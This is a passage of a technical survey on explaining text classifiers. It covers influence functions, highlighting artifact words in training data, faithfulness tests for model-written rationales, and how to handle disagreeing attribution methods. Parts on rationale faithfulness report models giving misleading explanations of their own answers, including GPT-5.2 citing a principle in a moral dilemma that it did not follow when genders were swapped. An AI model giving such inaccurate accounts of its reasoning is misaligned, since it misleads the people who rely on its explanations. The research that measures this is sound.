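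Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on a minimally edited wrong one. For reflexives, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. This suggests another way to combine counterfactuals with influence functions for text classifiers, though they did not test it on classifiers. The counterfactual supplies the edited text, and subtracting the two influence scores should favour training examples that concern the changed word over those that merely share the topic.

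Other work reduces the computation needed for large models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scales up the approach using a damped approximation of the Hessian and interprets the scores as Bae and colleagues do. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids calculating a gradient for every training text. It adjusts one copy of the model towards an output and another away from it, then looks for training texts whose loss differs between the copies.

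### Choosing a few examples to show

The top of an influence ranking often contains near-duplicates. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) propose choosing examples that are influential but also represent the other candidates. They start with the 100 top-ranked training texts and add one at a time, choosing the text with the highest value of

(gain + 1)^λ / cost^(1−λ)

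The gain is how much adding a new text would raise the sum of every candidate's similarity to the most similar chosen text. The penalty is low for influential texts, and λ sets the balance, from only influence at 0 to only coverage at 1.

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, have costs of 1, 1.5 and 2. A and B are near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to C. With λ at 0.5, the method chooses A first. Adding B would then gain only 0.1, because A already represents it, while adding C would gain 0.9. The values are 0.86 for B and 0.97 for C, so the method chooses C, although B has more influence.

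Schoenegger and Roth judge a set of training examples by how well a weighted average of the examples' gradients reproduces the test text's gradient. A score of 0 decibels means the set does no better than using no examples. They tested sets of ten examples on three language models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The most influential examples scored about −22 decibels, far below random examples at −2.6. Balancing influence with coverage raised the score only to about −20. Word matching with BM25 scored 22 decibels by itself and 30 with the balanced selection.

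These results don't show that influence scores are useless, because the weights in the average must add up to one, so a set of examples with very large gradients overshoots the target and scores poorly. The least influential examples scored −0.1, which is slightly worse than using no examples but still better than the most influential ones. The score had almost no correlation (0.09) with whether training on the chosen examples made the model's original output more likely, though the correlation was 0.58 among selections that scored above zero. The evaluation did not include a user study.

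For a text classifier, a reasonable procedure is to rank the training texts by relative influence and apply the balanced selection to the top 100. Three to five texts, each shown with its training label, are enough to read. Including one that opposes the prediction can reveal a mislabelled text that a list of supporting examples would omit.

### Highlighting words in the training examples

Even with a well-chosen list of training examples, the reader still has to work out what they have in common. Training-feature attribution, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues developed in a separate paper to detect artifacts, highlights the words responsible. It has four steps.

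1. Retrieve influential examples. Collect texts on which the classifier may be relying on an artifact, such as its mistakes. For each one, rank the training texts by relative influence or Euclidean similarity.

2. Highlight the words that make each training text influential. One way is to calculate the gradient of the influence score with respect to each word's embedding in the training text. A word gets a high score if a small change to its embedding would change the training text's influence on the prediction. Integrated gradients can replace the plain gradient.

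3. Aggregate the highlights. For an artifact that consists of single words, take the top word from each of the most and least influential training texts and count which words recur. Alternatively, train a small logistic regression to tell the most influential texts from the least influential by their words, and list the words with the highest weights. A pattern such as repeated phrasing requires someone to read the highlighted texts.

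4. Verify the suspected artifact by editing. Change or mask the word in new inputs and count how often the label flips.

The highlights can reveal a pattern that the test text doesn't contain. In an illustration from the paper, a classifier wrongly labels "yo! that's sick" as toxic. Highlighting the exclamation mark in an influential training example, "shut up!", suggests that the classifier has learned to associate punctuation with toxicity.

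### Tests on known and unknown artifacts

The test on film reviews with numerical ratings used 100 reviews from IMDB. As already mentioned, integrated gradients alone put a number among the top five words for 78% of them, and relative influence alone never did. The combinations varied widely:

| How the training texts were ranked | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | Logistic regression on words |
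|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean similarity | 84% | 53% | 99% |
| Relative influence | 98% | 78% | 48% |

The best combination used similarity, the way of ranking the texts that takes the least compute. But logistic regression did best with similarity and worst with relative influence, so neither step has a safe default. A developer who doesn't know the artifact in advance can't tell which combination will find it, and should try more than one.

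To study the shared-words artifact, Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 1,000 sentence pairs from HANS, a dataset designed to expose it, and examined cases in which BERT made the mistake. They checked whether the top highlighted word in the retrieved training pair appeared in both of the pair's sentences. It did in 81% of cases when similarity was combined with integrated gradients, 40% when relative influence was combined with integrated gradients, and 17% for random choice. Similarity and relative influence had retrieved training pairs with about the same word overlap in the team's earlier comparison, so the difference probably comes from the highlighting.

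Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for artifacts that nobody had reported. In a classifier of offensive tweets, influential examples alone revealed no obvious artifacts. After the researchers excluded words from a list of hate speech, training-feature attribution identified "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". They masked each word in tweets that contained it. Masking "white" flipped 33.3% of predictions, "you" 13.6%, "is" 12.5%, "@" 10.5%, "!" 7.6% and "trash" 5.0%, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

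The classifier relied on these words, but they may not all be artifacts. "White trash" is an insult, so a good classifier should sometimes respond to both words. It is harder to defend a label that depends on "@" or "is".

Another test used yes-or-no questions about a passage. For questions such as "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training examples tended to have the same "Is X the same as Y?" form. Rewording the questions as "Is X and Y the same?" flipped 10% of the answers, although none should have changed. Asking "Is X different from Y?" flipped only 23%, although every answer should have reversed.

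### Whether people find artifacts this way

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a user study with nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing. The researchers planted artifacts in the training reviews, for example by adding one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "bizarre", to positive reviews. Other artifacts used first names or pronouns. Each student did three tasks, each with a different kind of explanation and artifact. In each task, they saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews, could try their own texts on the classifier, and then named the words they suspected were artifacts.

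| Explanation | Artifacts identified | Calls to the classifier | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Word scores on the review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only influential examples mostly gave up early. Combining examples with word scores worked best, but it also took the most time and calls to the classifier. Some of the improvement may come from this extra checking, which the highlights may have encouraged. With nine students, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% is suggestive at most, and even the best method missed more than half of the artifacts. The combined condition highlighted words in the training examples but did not show training examples next to word scores for the review, so the study didn't test whether displaying the two separately would help.

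Editing the inputs in the final step confirms that the classifier relies on a word, but doesn't show that the highlighted training texts caused that reliance. To check this, a developer has to remove or correct those texts, retrain the classifier and see whether it relies on the word less. Sindlinger and colleagues designed their experiment around this kind of check, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers.

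The validation data must also contain the artifact. All 100 reviews in the IMDB test had ratings because Ross and colleagues had already used MiCE to discover the problem. A developer without such a lead could also start by searching for small edits. If the edits keep changing the same kind of word, the developer can use texts containing such words as the validation set, then apply training-feature attribution to look for the training examples that caused the pattern.

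## Writing a rationale that reflects the classifier

Word scores, edits and influence estimates all require running the classifier or computing its gradients, but a language model can write a convincing rationale for a label without any access to the classifier that assigned it. How much readers can learn about the classifier from a rationale depends first on which model writes it and what information that model has.

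### Which model writes the rationale

A language model that acts as the classifier can also write the rationale. It can write the reason before the label, as in chain-of-thought prompting, or after it. Developers can also train one model to produce both. An encoder such as BERT can't write a rationale because its last layer outputs only a score for each label, so a second model has to write the reasons for its predictions.

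The second model usually receives the text and the predicted label. Given "best unpredictable comedy" and "positive", it might write, "The reviewer calls the film the best and finds it unpredictable." This rationale matches the toy classifier, which has positive weights for both words. A classifier that labels every text containing "comedy" positive and ignores all other words would give this text the same label. The second model would then receive the same information and might write the same rationale, which would be wrong for this classifier.

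A second model that is given only the text and the predicted label has the same input for any two classifiers that agree on the prediction. Its rationale justifies the label, but explains the classifier only if the classifier happens to use the same reasons. The rationale would reflect the classifier more reliably if the second model also had evidence from the classifier itself.

When one model both labels the text and writes the rationale, the order of the two steps affects which kinds of faithfulness the rationale can have. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, distinguish causal from explanatory faithfulness. A rationale is causally faithful if the label depends on it, which is possible only when the model writes the rationale first. It is explanatorily faithful if it describes how the model reached the label, which a rationale written after the label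 can still do.

### The counterfactual test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known test of whether rationales are faithful. The test inserts a word or short phrase that changes the model's label, and the rationale for the new text fails if it doesn't mention the insertion.

One example comes from e-SNLI, which adds human-written explanations to the SNLI sentence pairs. The first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model labelled the pair neutral. Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence changed the label to contradiction, but the new rationale, "A man is not a tall person," didn't mention the colour.

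To find such insertions, Atanasova and colleagues trained an editor much like the one in MiCE. The editor proposed four insertions at each of four positions. They also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. They tested both methods on small T5 models in four set-ups, which differed in whether one model or two produced the label and rationale, and in whether the rationale was conditioned on a label.

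Together, the two kinds of insertion exposed unfaithful rationales for 31% to 37% of the e-SNLI pairs, 49% to 59% of the commonsense questions and 43% to 52% of the ComVE examples, depending on the set-up. In ComVE, the model picks the sentence that violates common sense. No set-up was consistently the most faithful.

These percentages are not overall rates of unfaithfulness, because more attempts would probably expose more failures, and a rationale that mentions the inserted word may be wrong about everything else. An insertion could also change the prediction indirectly, by making the model rely on different words in the original text. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare and argue that a rationale should mention the insertion anyway. An automatic search would miss a paraphrase of the inserted word, but they checked 800 cases by hand and found none.

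Their other test resembles the sufficiency drop. They build a new input from the reasons in the rationale and check whether the model gives the same label. For one e-SNLI pair labelled neutral, the rationale was that people talking does not mean they are having a chat. The model switched to entailment when given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", so the stated reason did not support the label. This test found unfaithful rationales for 8% to 10% of all e-SNLI pairs and 23% to 40% of ComVE texts. It works only when rationales follow a predictable form, and the team could not adapt it to the commonsense questions.

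### Probability shifts and concepts

A model can pass the counterfactual test perfectly by copying the whole input into every rationale. Siegel and colleagues conclude that a good test must also count mentions of words that made no difference to the prediction. They also object to counting only label changes, because a shift from 49% to 51% can change the label while a much larger shift from 1% to 49% may not.

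Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test, measures how far an insertion shifts the predicted probabilities:

shift = ½ Σ |P_before(label) − P_after(label)|

The sum is over all labels. The score is the correlation, across many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word.

The toy classifier shows why this is stricter. It gives "best comedy" a 0.690 probability of being positive. The table shows four insertions and two imaginary models that write rationales for the results.

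| Inserted word | P(positive) after | Shift | Does model A mention it? | Does model B mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predictable | 0.450 | 0.240 | yes | yes |
| unpredictable | 0.858 | 0.168 | yes | no |
| odd | 0.690 | 0 | no | yes |
| long | 0.690 | 0 | no | no |

Only "predictable" changes the label, and both models' rationales include it, so both pass the original test. The correlation is 0.97 for model A and 0.17 for model B. A model that copied every input into its rationale would include all four words, so the rationale would not show which ones mattered.

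The difference also appeared when Siegel and colleagues tested real models, three versions of Llama 2 that are now several generations old. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the original test found only 24% to 32% of the relevant rationales unfaithful, the best result on any of the three datasets. But the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.08, because the rationales repeated much of the input. Writing the reason before the label doesn't reliably make it a better description. On e-SNLI, the largest model's correlation was 0.41 when it wrote the label first and 0.30 when it wrote the reason first, but on ComVE it was 0.17 with the label first and 0.24 with the reason first.

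Many commercial models don't reveal probabilities. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) found that a simpler version, which records only whether the label changed, accounts for 92% of the variation in the original correlation. Both versions favour short rationales when few insertions matter. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the label of Qwen2.5 72B, so a long rationale had many chances to mention an inserted word that made no difference and few to mention one that did.

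Siegel and colleagues corrected for this by prompting 41 instruction-tuned models for rationales of several lengths and measuring how well a word's mention in the rationale distinguished words that changed the label from words that didn't. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, though even the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes omitted a word that had reversed a confident prediction. The researchers caution that these were ordinary tasks, which give a model little incentive to hide how it reached a correct answer.

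Other tests change concepts instead of single words. Matton and colleagues (2025) change one concept in the input at a time and use a language model to judge how much importance the rationale gives it. This catches paraphrases, but the edits can be unrealistic. When Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to breast cancer records in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, it produced patients with medically inconsistent details.

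*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a test that changes the model's internal state and leaves the input alone. It first identifies concepts that are active both when the model answers directly and when it reasons in writing. It then subtracts those shared concepts from the internal state behind the direct answer and measures the effect:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared concepts)

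A large drop means that the answer depends on concepts that were also active during the reasoning, but a reader may not find those concepts in the text. The test also requires access to the model's internals.

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) that most tests of this kind measure only self-consistency, because they compare some of a model's outputs with others and never examine how the model reached its answer. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the Shapley values of the input words for the answer with those for the explanation. They present it as a measure of self-consistency too.

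The objection weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. When an insertion changes the label, the label depended on it, so a rationale that never mentions it omits something relevant. But a rationale could mention every influential word and still misdescribe how the model combined them. "Self-consistency" is also the wrong name when a second model writes the rationale, because the test then compares one model's text with another model's behaviour.

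One way to check the tests themselves is to use models whose reasons are known in advance. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this by editing facts stored in a model. One model is edited to store the fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is faithful only to the first model, so a sound test should score it higher for that model.

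### Whether a language model can explain itself

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that these texts are not explanations. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts another series of words. It has no record of the parameters, activations or training data behind the first answer, so Sarkar argues that its account cannot reflect them, even by accident. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

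The practical risk is that people trust generated rationales. Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had invented were real and accepted its assurance that they were. Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, add that readers fill the gaps in an incomplete explanation from their own understanding of language. This is especially easy with text because readers often already have a view about why a review sounds positive. Sarkar would keep the rationales as an aid to critical thinking, with a notice that the model cannot explain its own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against its answer.

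The claim of impossibility is too strong. A model that writes a label and a rationale in one run computes each new word partly from internal states it formed while reading the text and choosing the label. Sarkar considers this case and argues that the rationale still has no grounding in the mechanism. Researchers can measure whether any useful information from those states reaches the rationale, and early tests on T5 by Wiegreffe and colleagues suggested a link between label and rationale.

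The strongest recent evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, yes-or-no decisions about people described in a short text, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar case, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The similar cases came from real data and mostly differed in one or two details. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

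gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Raising accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, is a gain of 25%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%.

To test whether explanations help only because they contain sensible reasoning about the task, Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful, even when the other model was stronger. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model has no special access to its own reasons. However, the result concerns behaviour, so it leaves open whether the explanation describes the mechanism.

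The same study found that 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong after reading them. GPT-5.2 justified its choice in a moral dilemma by citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it took active measures when the researchers swapped the genders of the people at risk.

A second model that writes a rationale for an encoder's prediction has no privileged access to how the encoder reached it, however well the second model writes. Any information it uses about the encoder's reasoning has to come from the feature attributions, counterfactuals and influence functions.

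### Filling a template

A fixed template is the safest way to put that evidence into words. For "best unpredictable comedy", it could produce: "The classifier gives this text a probability of 0.858 of being positive. Without 'best' the probability would be 0.450, and without 'unpredictable' it would be 0.690. Replacing 'best' with 'finest' changes the label to negative." Each sentence gives a measured result, so the text is as reliable as the scores and edits behind it.

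The template can't be used to say that the reviewer was pleasantly surprised or to connect two words through an idea. Hong and Roth found that the sentences about word scores add little to the scores themselves, so the edit is the more useful part.

Researchers have mostly used such templates to make models' answers more accurate. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier systems that did this by turning highlights into text and feeding it back to a model. It notes that the text from one of these systems was never checked for faithfulness.

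### G-TEx

Yuan and colleagues' own system, G-TEx, builds highlights into the model that writes the rationale. It has four steps:

1. Train a base model, T5 or BART, to predict only the label.
2. Find the attention head that matters most to the prediction and use its weights to score single tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of spans.
3. Turn the highlights into a graph in which each token is a node and lines connect the highlighted tokens.
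4. Add a graph layer three-quarters of the way up the encoder, then train the whole model to write the label and a rationale. The layer updates each token's representation using those of the tokens it is connected to.

People wrote the training rationales in e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA. To measure faithfulness, Yuan and colleagues inserted random adjectives and counted the texts for which at least one insertion changed the label but did not appear in the rationale. They compared G-TEx with a model without highlights and one with the highlighted words added to its input. The table gives the share of all texts with such a failure, using span pairs for e-SNLI and single tokens for ComVE.

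| Data and model | No highlights | Highlights added to the input | G-TEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, T5 | 17.7% | 13.2% | 10.1% |
| e-SNLI, BART | 22.5% | 18.3% | 14.6% |
| ComVE, T5 | 69.0% | 68.9% | 57.5% |
| ComVE, BART | 70.5% | 68.8% | 58.3% |

The largest improvement, 12.2 percentage points for BART on ComVE, is less impressive than it looks because a text can avoid failure either when the rationale mentions the insertion or when no insertion changes the label. With T5 on ComVE, the failure rate among texts whose label changed fell only from 92.4% to 90.5%. Most of the improvement came from label changes becoming rarer, falling from about 75% of texts without highlights to 63% with G-TEx. On e-SNLI the rationales did improve, with failures among texts whose label changed falling from 47.7% to 33.3%.

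The type of highlight also mattered. On ComVE, T5 failed on 76% to 77% of texts with token pairs or span pairs, which was worse than with no highlights. On ECQA, the best version of G-TEx with T5 lowered failures from 24.8% to 21.2%, while every BART model, with or without G-TEx, failed on every text.

Three doctoral students rated 100 rationales from each model on a scale of 1 to 7 and noticed little difference. For overall quality on e-SNLI, the model without highlights scored 6.28, and the G-TEx versions scored between 6.06 and 6.37. On ECQA, the model without highlights scored 5.53, and the G-TEx versions scored between 5.20 and 5.63. Token pairs reduced redundancy on ECQA, improving that rating from 4.41 to 4.82, but the students often disagreed.

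G-TEx also may not suit anyone who wants to explain a classifier already in use. It takes its highlights from the base model, but the final model is newly trained, makes its own predictions and gives rationales about those predictions. The tests therefore don't show that G-TEx explains the base model, let alone that it could explain a separate encoder.

### CLUE

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method that needs no training and explains why a language model is unsure whether evidence supports a claim. Sun's thesis reprints both the G-TEx and CLUE papers as examples of using highlights to make rationales more faithful.

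CLUE starts by measuring the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for "supports", "refutes" and "neutral":

u = −Σ P(label) log P(label)

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when the labels are equally likely. With two labels and natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.69. The toy classifier's prediction for "best unpredictable comedy" has an entropy of 0.41.

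Next, CLUE uses the model's attention weights to find pairs of spans that connect the claim with each of two pieces of evidence, or the two pieces with each other. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE puts the three most important pairs into a prompt, and the model writes its verdict and an explanation of its uncertainty. A second version also steers the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the weight on every token outside the chosen spans by 0.01 and rescales the rest. The steering starts before the model gives its verdict, so it may alter the prediction as well as the rationale.

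Sun and colleagues tested CLUE on 600 health claims from HealthVer and 600 claims from DRUID, which are more varied, using three models with 9 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted the correlational test to measure changes in entropy. Ordinary prompting gave correlations between −0.13 and −0.03, so the explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than others. CLUE's correlations were between 0.005 and 0.089 without steering and between 0.020 and 0.102 with it.

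CLUE improved every result, but a correlation of 0.1 is still weak. The explanations also covered at most 44% of the span pairs in the prompt. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained for step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.12 on HealthVer with ordinary prompting, higher than any of the other models did with CLUE. CLUE with steering raised its score to 0.18. The choice of model may matter at least as much as the highlights.

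The human ratings also require careful interpretation. Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, and Sun and colleagues report that CLUE came first 68% to 76% of the time, depending on the criterion. These figures appear to count a first place for either of two versions of CLUE, against a single alternative. If so, random ranking would put CLUE first about 67% of the time. The average ranks for overall quality were nearly equal, at 1.97 for ordinary prompting and 1.91 and 1.93 for the versions of CLUE, where 1 is best. Agreement between raters was close to zero on most criteria.

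### Revising a draft

Another approach is to let a model write freely and then correct the result. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) has a model criticise and rewrite its own draft, using feedback that can include the words that mattered most to the prediction. The paper evaluates the revisions with the counterfactual test, using 20 insertions for each text. Yuan and colleagues describe a related system by Chuang and colleagues that adds a faithfulness score to the prompt and repeats the revision until the score stabilises.

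This suits a fixed encoder because it does not change the classifier. Suppose the second model's draft for the toy text is "The reviewer enjoys comedies that surprise." The word scores show that "best" matters most and "comedy" least, but the draft omits "best" and centers on comedy. A revision might read "The classifier relies mainly on 'best' and less on 'unpredictable'." The revision should keep the draft's claim about surprise only if removing the surprise from the text changes the prediction.

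Giving the second model word scores changes what the counterfactual test measures. If that model is instructed to mention high-scoring words and an inserted word scores high, passing the test mainly shows that the attribution method detected the insertion. The rationale could still be wrong about how the word affected the prediction, so a reviewer should also test its claims with edits that were not given to the second model.

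### Whether one improvement carries over to other measures

A rationale revised or trained to do well on one faithfulness measure may do no better on another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework called FaithMATE. They sampled several chains of reasoning for each question, scored them on one faithfulness measure, and trained the model either to prefer the best chain to the worst or to imitate the best. They then evaluated the trained model on the other measures.

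Four of the measures alter the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. They cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake into it, replace it with meaningless symbols or paraphrase it. The answer should change in the first three cases and stay the same after a paraphrase. Another kind of measure alters the model's parameters to make it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of the reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes.

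Training on one of the four measures that alter the text improved the parameter-based measure in 40 of 48 comparisons, and training on the parameter-based measure improved the text-altering ones in 47 of 55. Training on one text-altering measure improved another less often, in 96 of 144 comparisons. Training a model to respond to inserted mistakes made it less stable under paraphrase in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because one measure rewards sensitivity to changes in the text and the other rewards stability.

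The improvements were also small. On science questions, training with the meaningless-symbols measure raised the parameter-based score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 83% of the gain from training on that score directly. Combining two separately trained models often produced larger gains on the three measures that reward sensitivity, but usually reduced paraphrase stability.

FaithMATE tested models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and the models wrote their reasoning before their answers. Rationales that a second model writes for a finished classifier may behave differently. The parameter-based measure does not apply to them directly, because unlearning a fact in the second model cannot change the classifier's label. A developer who uses word scores to revise these rationales could save the insertion test for the final check, and include harmless insertions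 so that a longer rationale doesn't score higher just by mentioning more words.

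## What to do when the explanations disagree

A rationale and a set of word scores can give different reasons for the same prediction, and so can two sets of word scores. How to treat a conflict depends on which kinds of explanation disagree. Attribution methods all rank the words of the input, so their rankings are easy to compare. A rationale and an influential training example explain different things about a prediction, so both can be right even if they have nothing in common.

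### Comparing two rankings

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement between attribution methods (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*). Of the 25, 21 counted a different set of top features, 19 counted a top feature with the opposite sign, and 18 counted a different order. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

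Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Top-k overlap, which they call feature agreement, is the share of the k top-ranked words that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared word only if both methods put it in the same position. Suppose two methods rank the words of "best and most unpredictable comedy" like this:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
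| 1 | best | best |
| 2 | unpredictable | comedy |
| 3 | comedy | most |
| 4 | most | unpredictable |
| 5 | and | and |

With k at 3, both lists contain "best" and "comedy", but only "best" has the same position:

top-3 overlap = 2/3 = 0.67

rank agreement = 1/3 = 0.33

With k at 4, the overlap is 1 and the rank agreement is 0.25, so neither number means much unless k is known.

Kendall's tau uses the whole ranking. It takes the number of word pairs that both methods put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Here the methods disagree on two of the ten pairs, "unpredictable" versus "comedy" and "unpredictable" versus "most", so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

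Each measure can mislead. Two random rankings of n words share, on average, a fraction k/n of their top k words, so overlap grows with k even when the methods are unrelated. Rank agreement is so strict that it would be zero if method B had put "and" first and otherwise kept method A's order, although the top-3 overlap would still be 0.67.

Kendall's tau gives unimportant words as much weight as important ones. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two hypothetical methods both give "great" by far the highest score but rank the other six words in reverse order. Tau is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues therefore prefer Pearson's correlation. It was also higher than tau in their experiments, but partly because it is usually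 larger for the same data.

### How much attribution methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on an LSTM, a neural network older than BERT, that sorted news sentences into four topics. They set k at 11, a quarter of the average text length, and most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. Random rankings of 44 words would average about 0.02, so the methods did only slightly better than chance. The overlap was higher for some pairs, reaching 0.61 for plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input.

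Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) found in *Order in the Court* that agreement also depends on the classifier. They used 500 texts from each of five datasets. The average tau between methods was 0.43 for an LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For DistilBERT on pairs of questions, LIME's and DeepLIFT's rankings were practically unrelated (tau of 0.003).

Some of the disagreement comes from forcing every method to highlight the same number of words. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) instead selects each word whose score is above the text's average and higher than those of both its neighbours. This mainly helped integrated gradients and gradients multiplied by the input agree with other methods. The gain was small, and it disappeared when compared with highlighting a fixed number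 of words greater than five.

Practitioners have no settled way to handle disagreements between explanations. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 people said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. When participants had to choose between two conflicting explanations, a common reason for their choice was that it matched their intuition. Choosing this way tests plausibility and favours whatever the user already believed about the model.

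### Finding the cause

Two methods can differ without either being wrong, because they may measure different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as whole words, and comparing how they represent missing words, including any baseline. It then proposes rerunning each method with more samples or steps to see how much of the difference is approximation error. Sarpong and Commey would report a substantive disagreement only if the difference remains after these checks.

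A difference caused by the baseline is still worth reporting, because a feature that is relevant under one baseline can become irrelevant under another (*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, 2024).

Attribution scores can also cause confusion when a prompted language model writes out its reasoning before the label, because the attribution method may give high scores to the words of that reasoning. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against treating such scores as evidence of which words in the prompt mattered.

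Some disagreements have no stable resolution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear (vary together). If "special" and "effects" always occur together in the training data, one training run may give more weight to "special" and another to "effects". Averaging attributions over many retrained models gives a stable answer, but only by leaving such words tied. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may not match the classifier in use.

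### Averaging the scores

Averaging different methods' scores for the same classifier is a tempting solution, and there is a mathematical argument for it. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, measure error as the squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that actually occurs. They prove that

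error of the average = average error of the methods − spread of the methods

Suppose removing a word lowers the probability by 0.40, and two methods score the word 0.50 and 0.20. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.025. The mean of the two scores is 0.35, and its squared error is 0.0025. This is lower than the average error by 0.0225, which is the variance of the scores, since each is 0.15 from the mean and 0.15² = 0.0225.

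The theorem guarantees only that the average is at least as good as the typical method, so it can still be worse than the best one. If the first method had given the correct score of 0.40, averaging would have changed it to 0.30. Averaging also doesn't help if both methods make the same mistake. Decker and colleagues tested image classifiers, not text classifiers, and found that the plain average sometimes did worse than the best single method. A weighted average, with weights chosen separately for each prediction to minimise the error on 50 altered inputs, had the lowest error for all five models in their faithfulness test.

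Averaging can also hide a conflict. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives an example in which three methods score a feature v, v and −2v. The average is zero, so the feature looks irrelevant even though all three methods gave it weight. The paper proposes averaging the rankings instead and applying a penalty when the signs differ. Similar methods can dominate the combined result. In the DistilBERT experiments by Neely and colleagues, integrated gradients had a tau of 0.50 with its SHAP variant on film-review sentences, but only 0.05 with DeepLIFT.

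Agreement between explanations does not show that they are faithful. Neely and colleagues point out that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. Developers can also train a classifier so that its explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a training method that lets developers control how much the explanations disagree, and Jukić and colleagues raised agreement by penalising overly similar internal representations of the words in a text.

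There is some evidence for distrusting a method that disagrees with all the others. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences of tokens with random labels, so no position was informative and any method that favoured certain positions was biased. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal this bias because they were close to zero for every method. The link between disagreement and bias mostly held on a second task, which, unlike the random one, the models had learned well.

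An outlier is a reason for more testing, and averaging makes sense only for methods that measure the same quantity. If the averaged scores don't predict the effects of new edits better than the best single method does, it is better to show that method's scores and mention the disagreement.

Even faithfulness tests can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the error measure that Decker and colleagues use. They argue that the choice of test depends partly on what the explanation is meant to show about the model. If the highlighted words are presented as enough to produce the label, sufficiency is the appropriate test. Comprehensiveness is more relevant when the claim is that the prediction depended on those words.

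### Turning explanations into predictions

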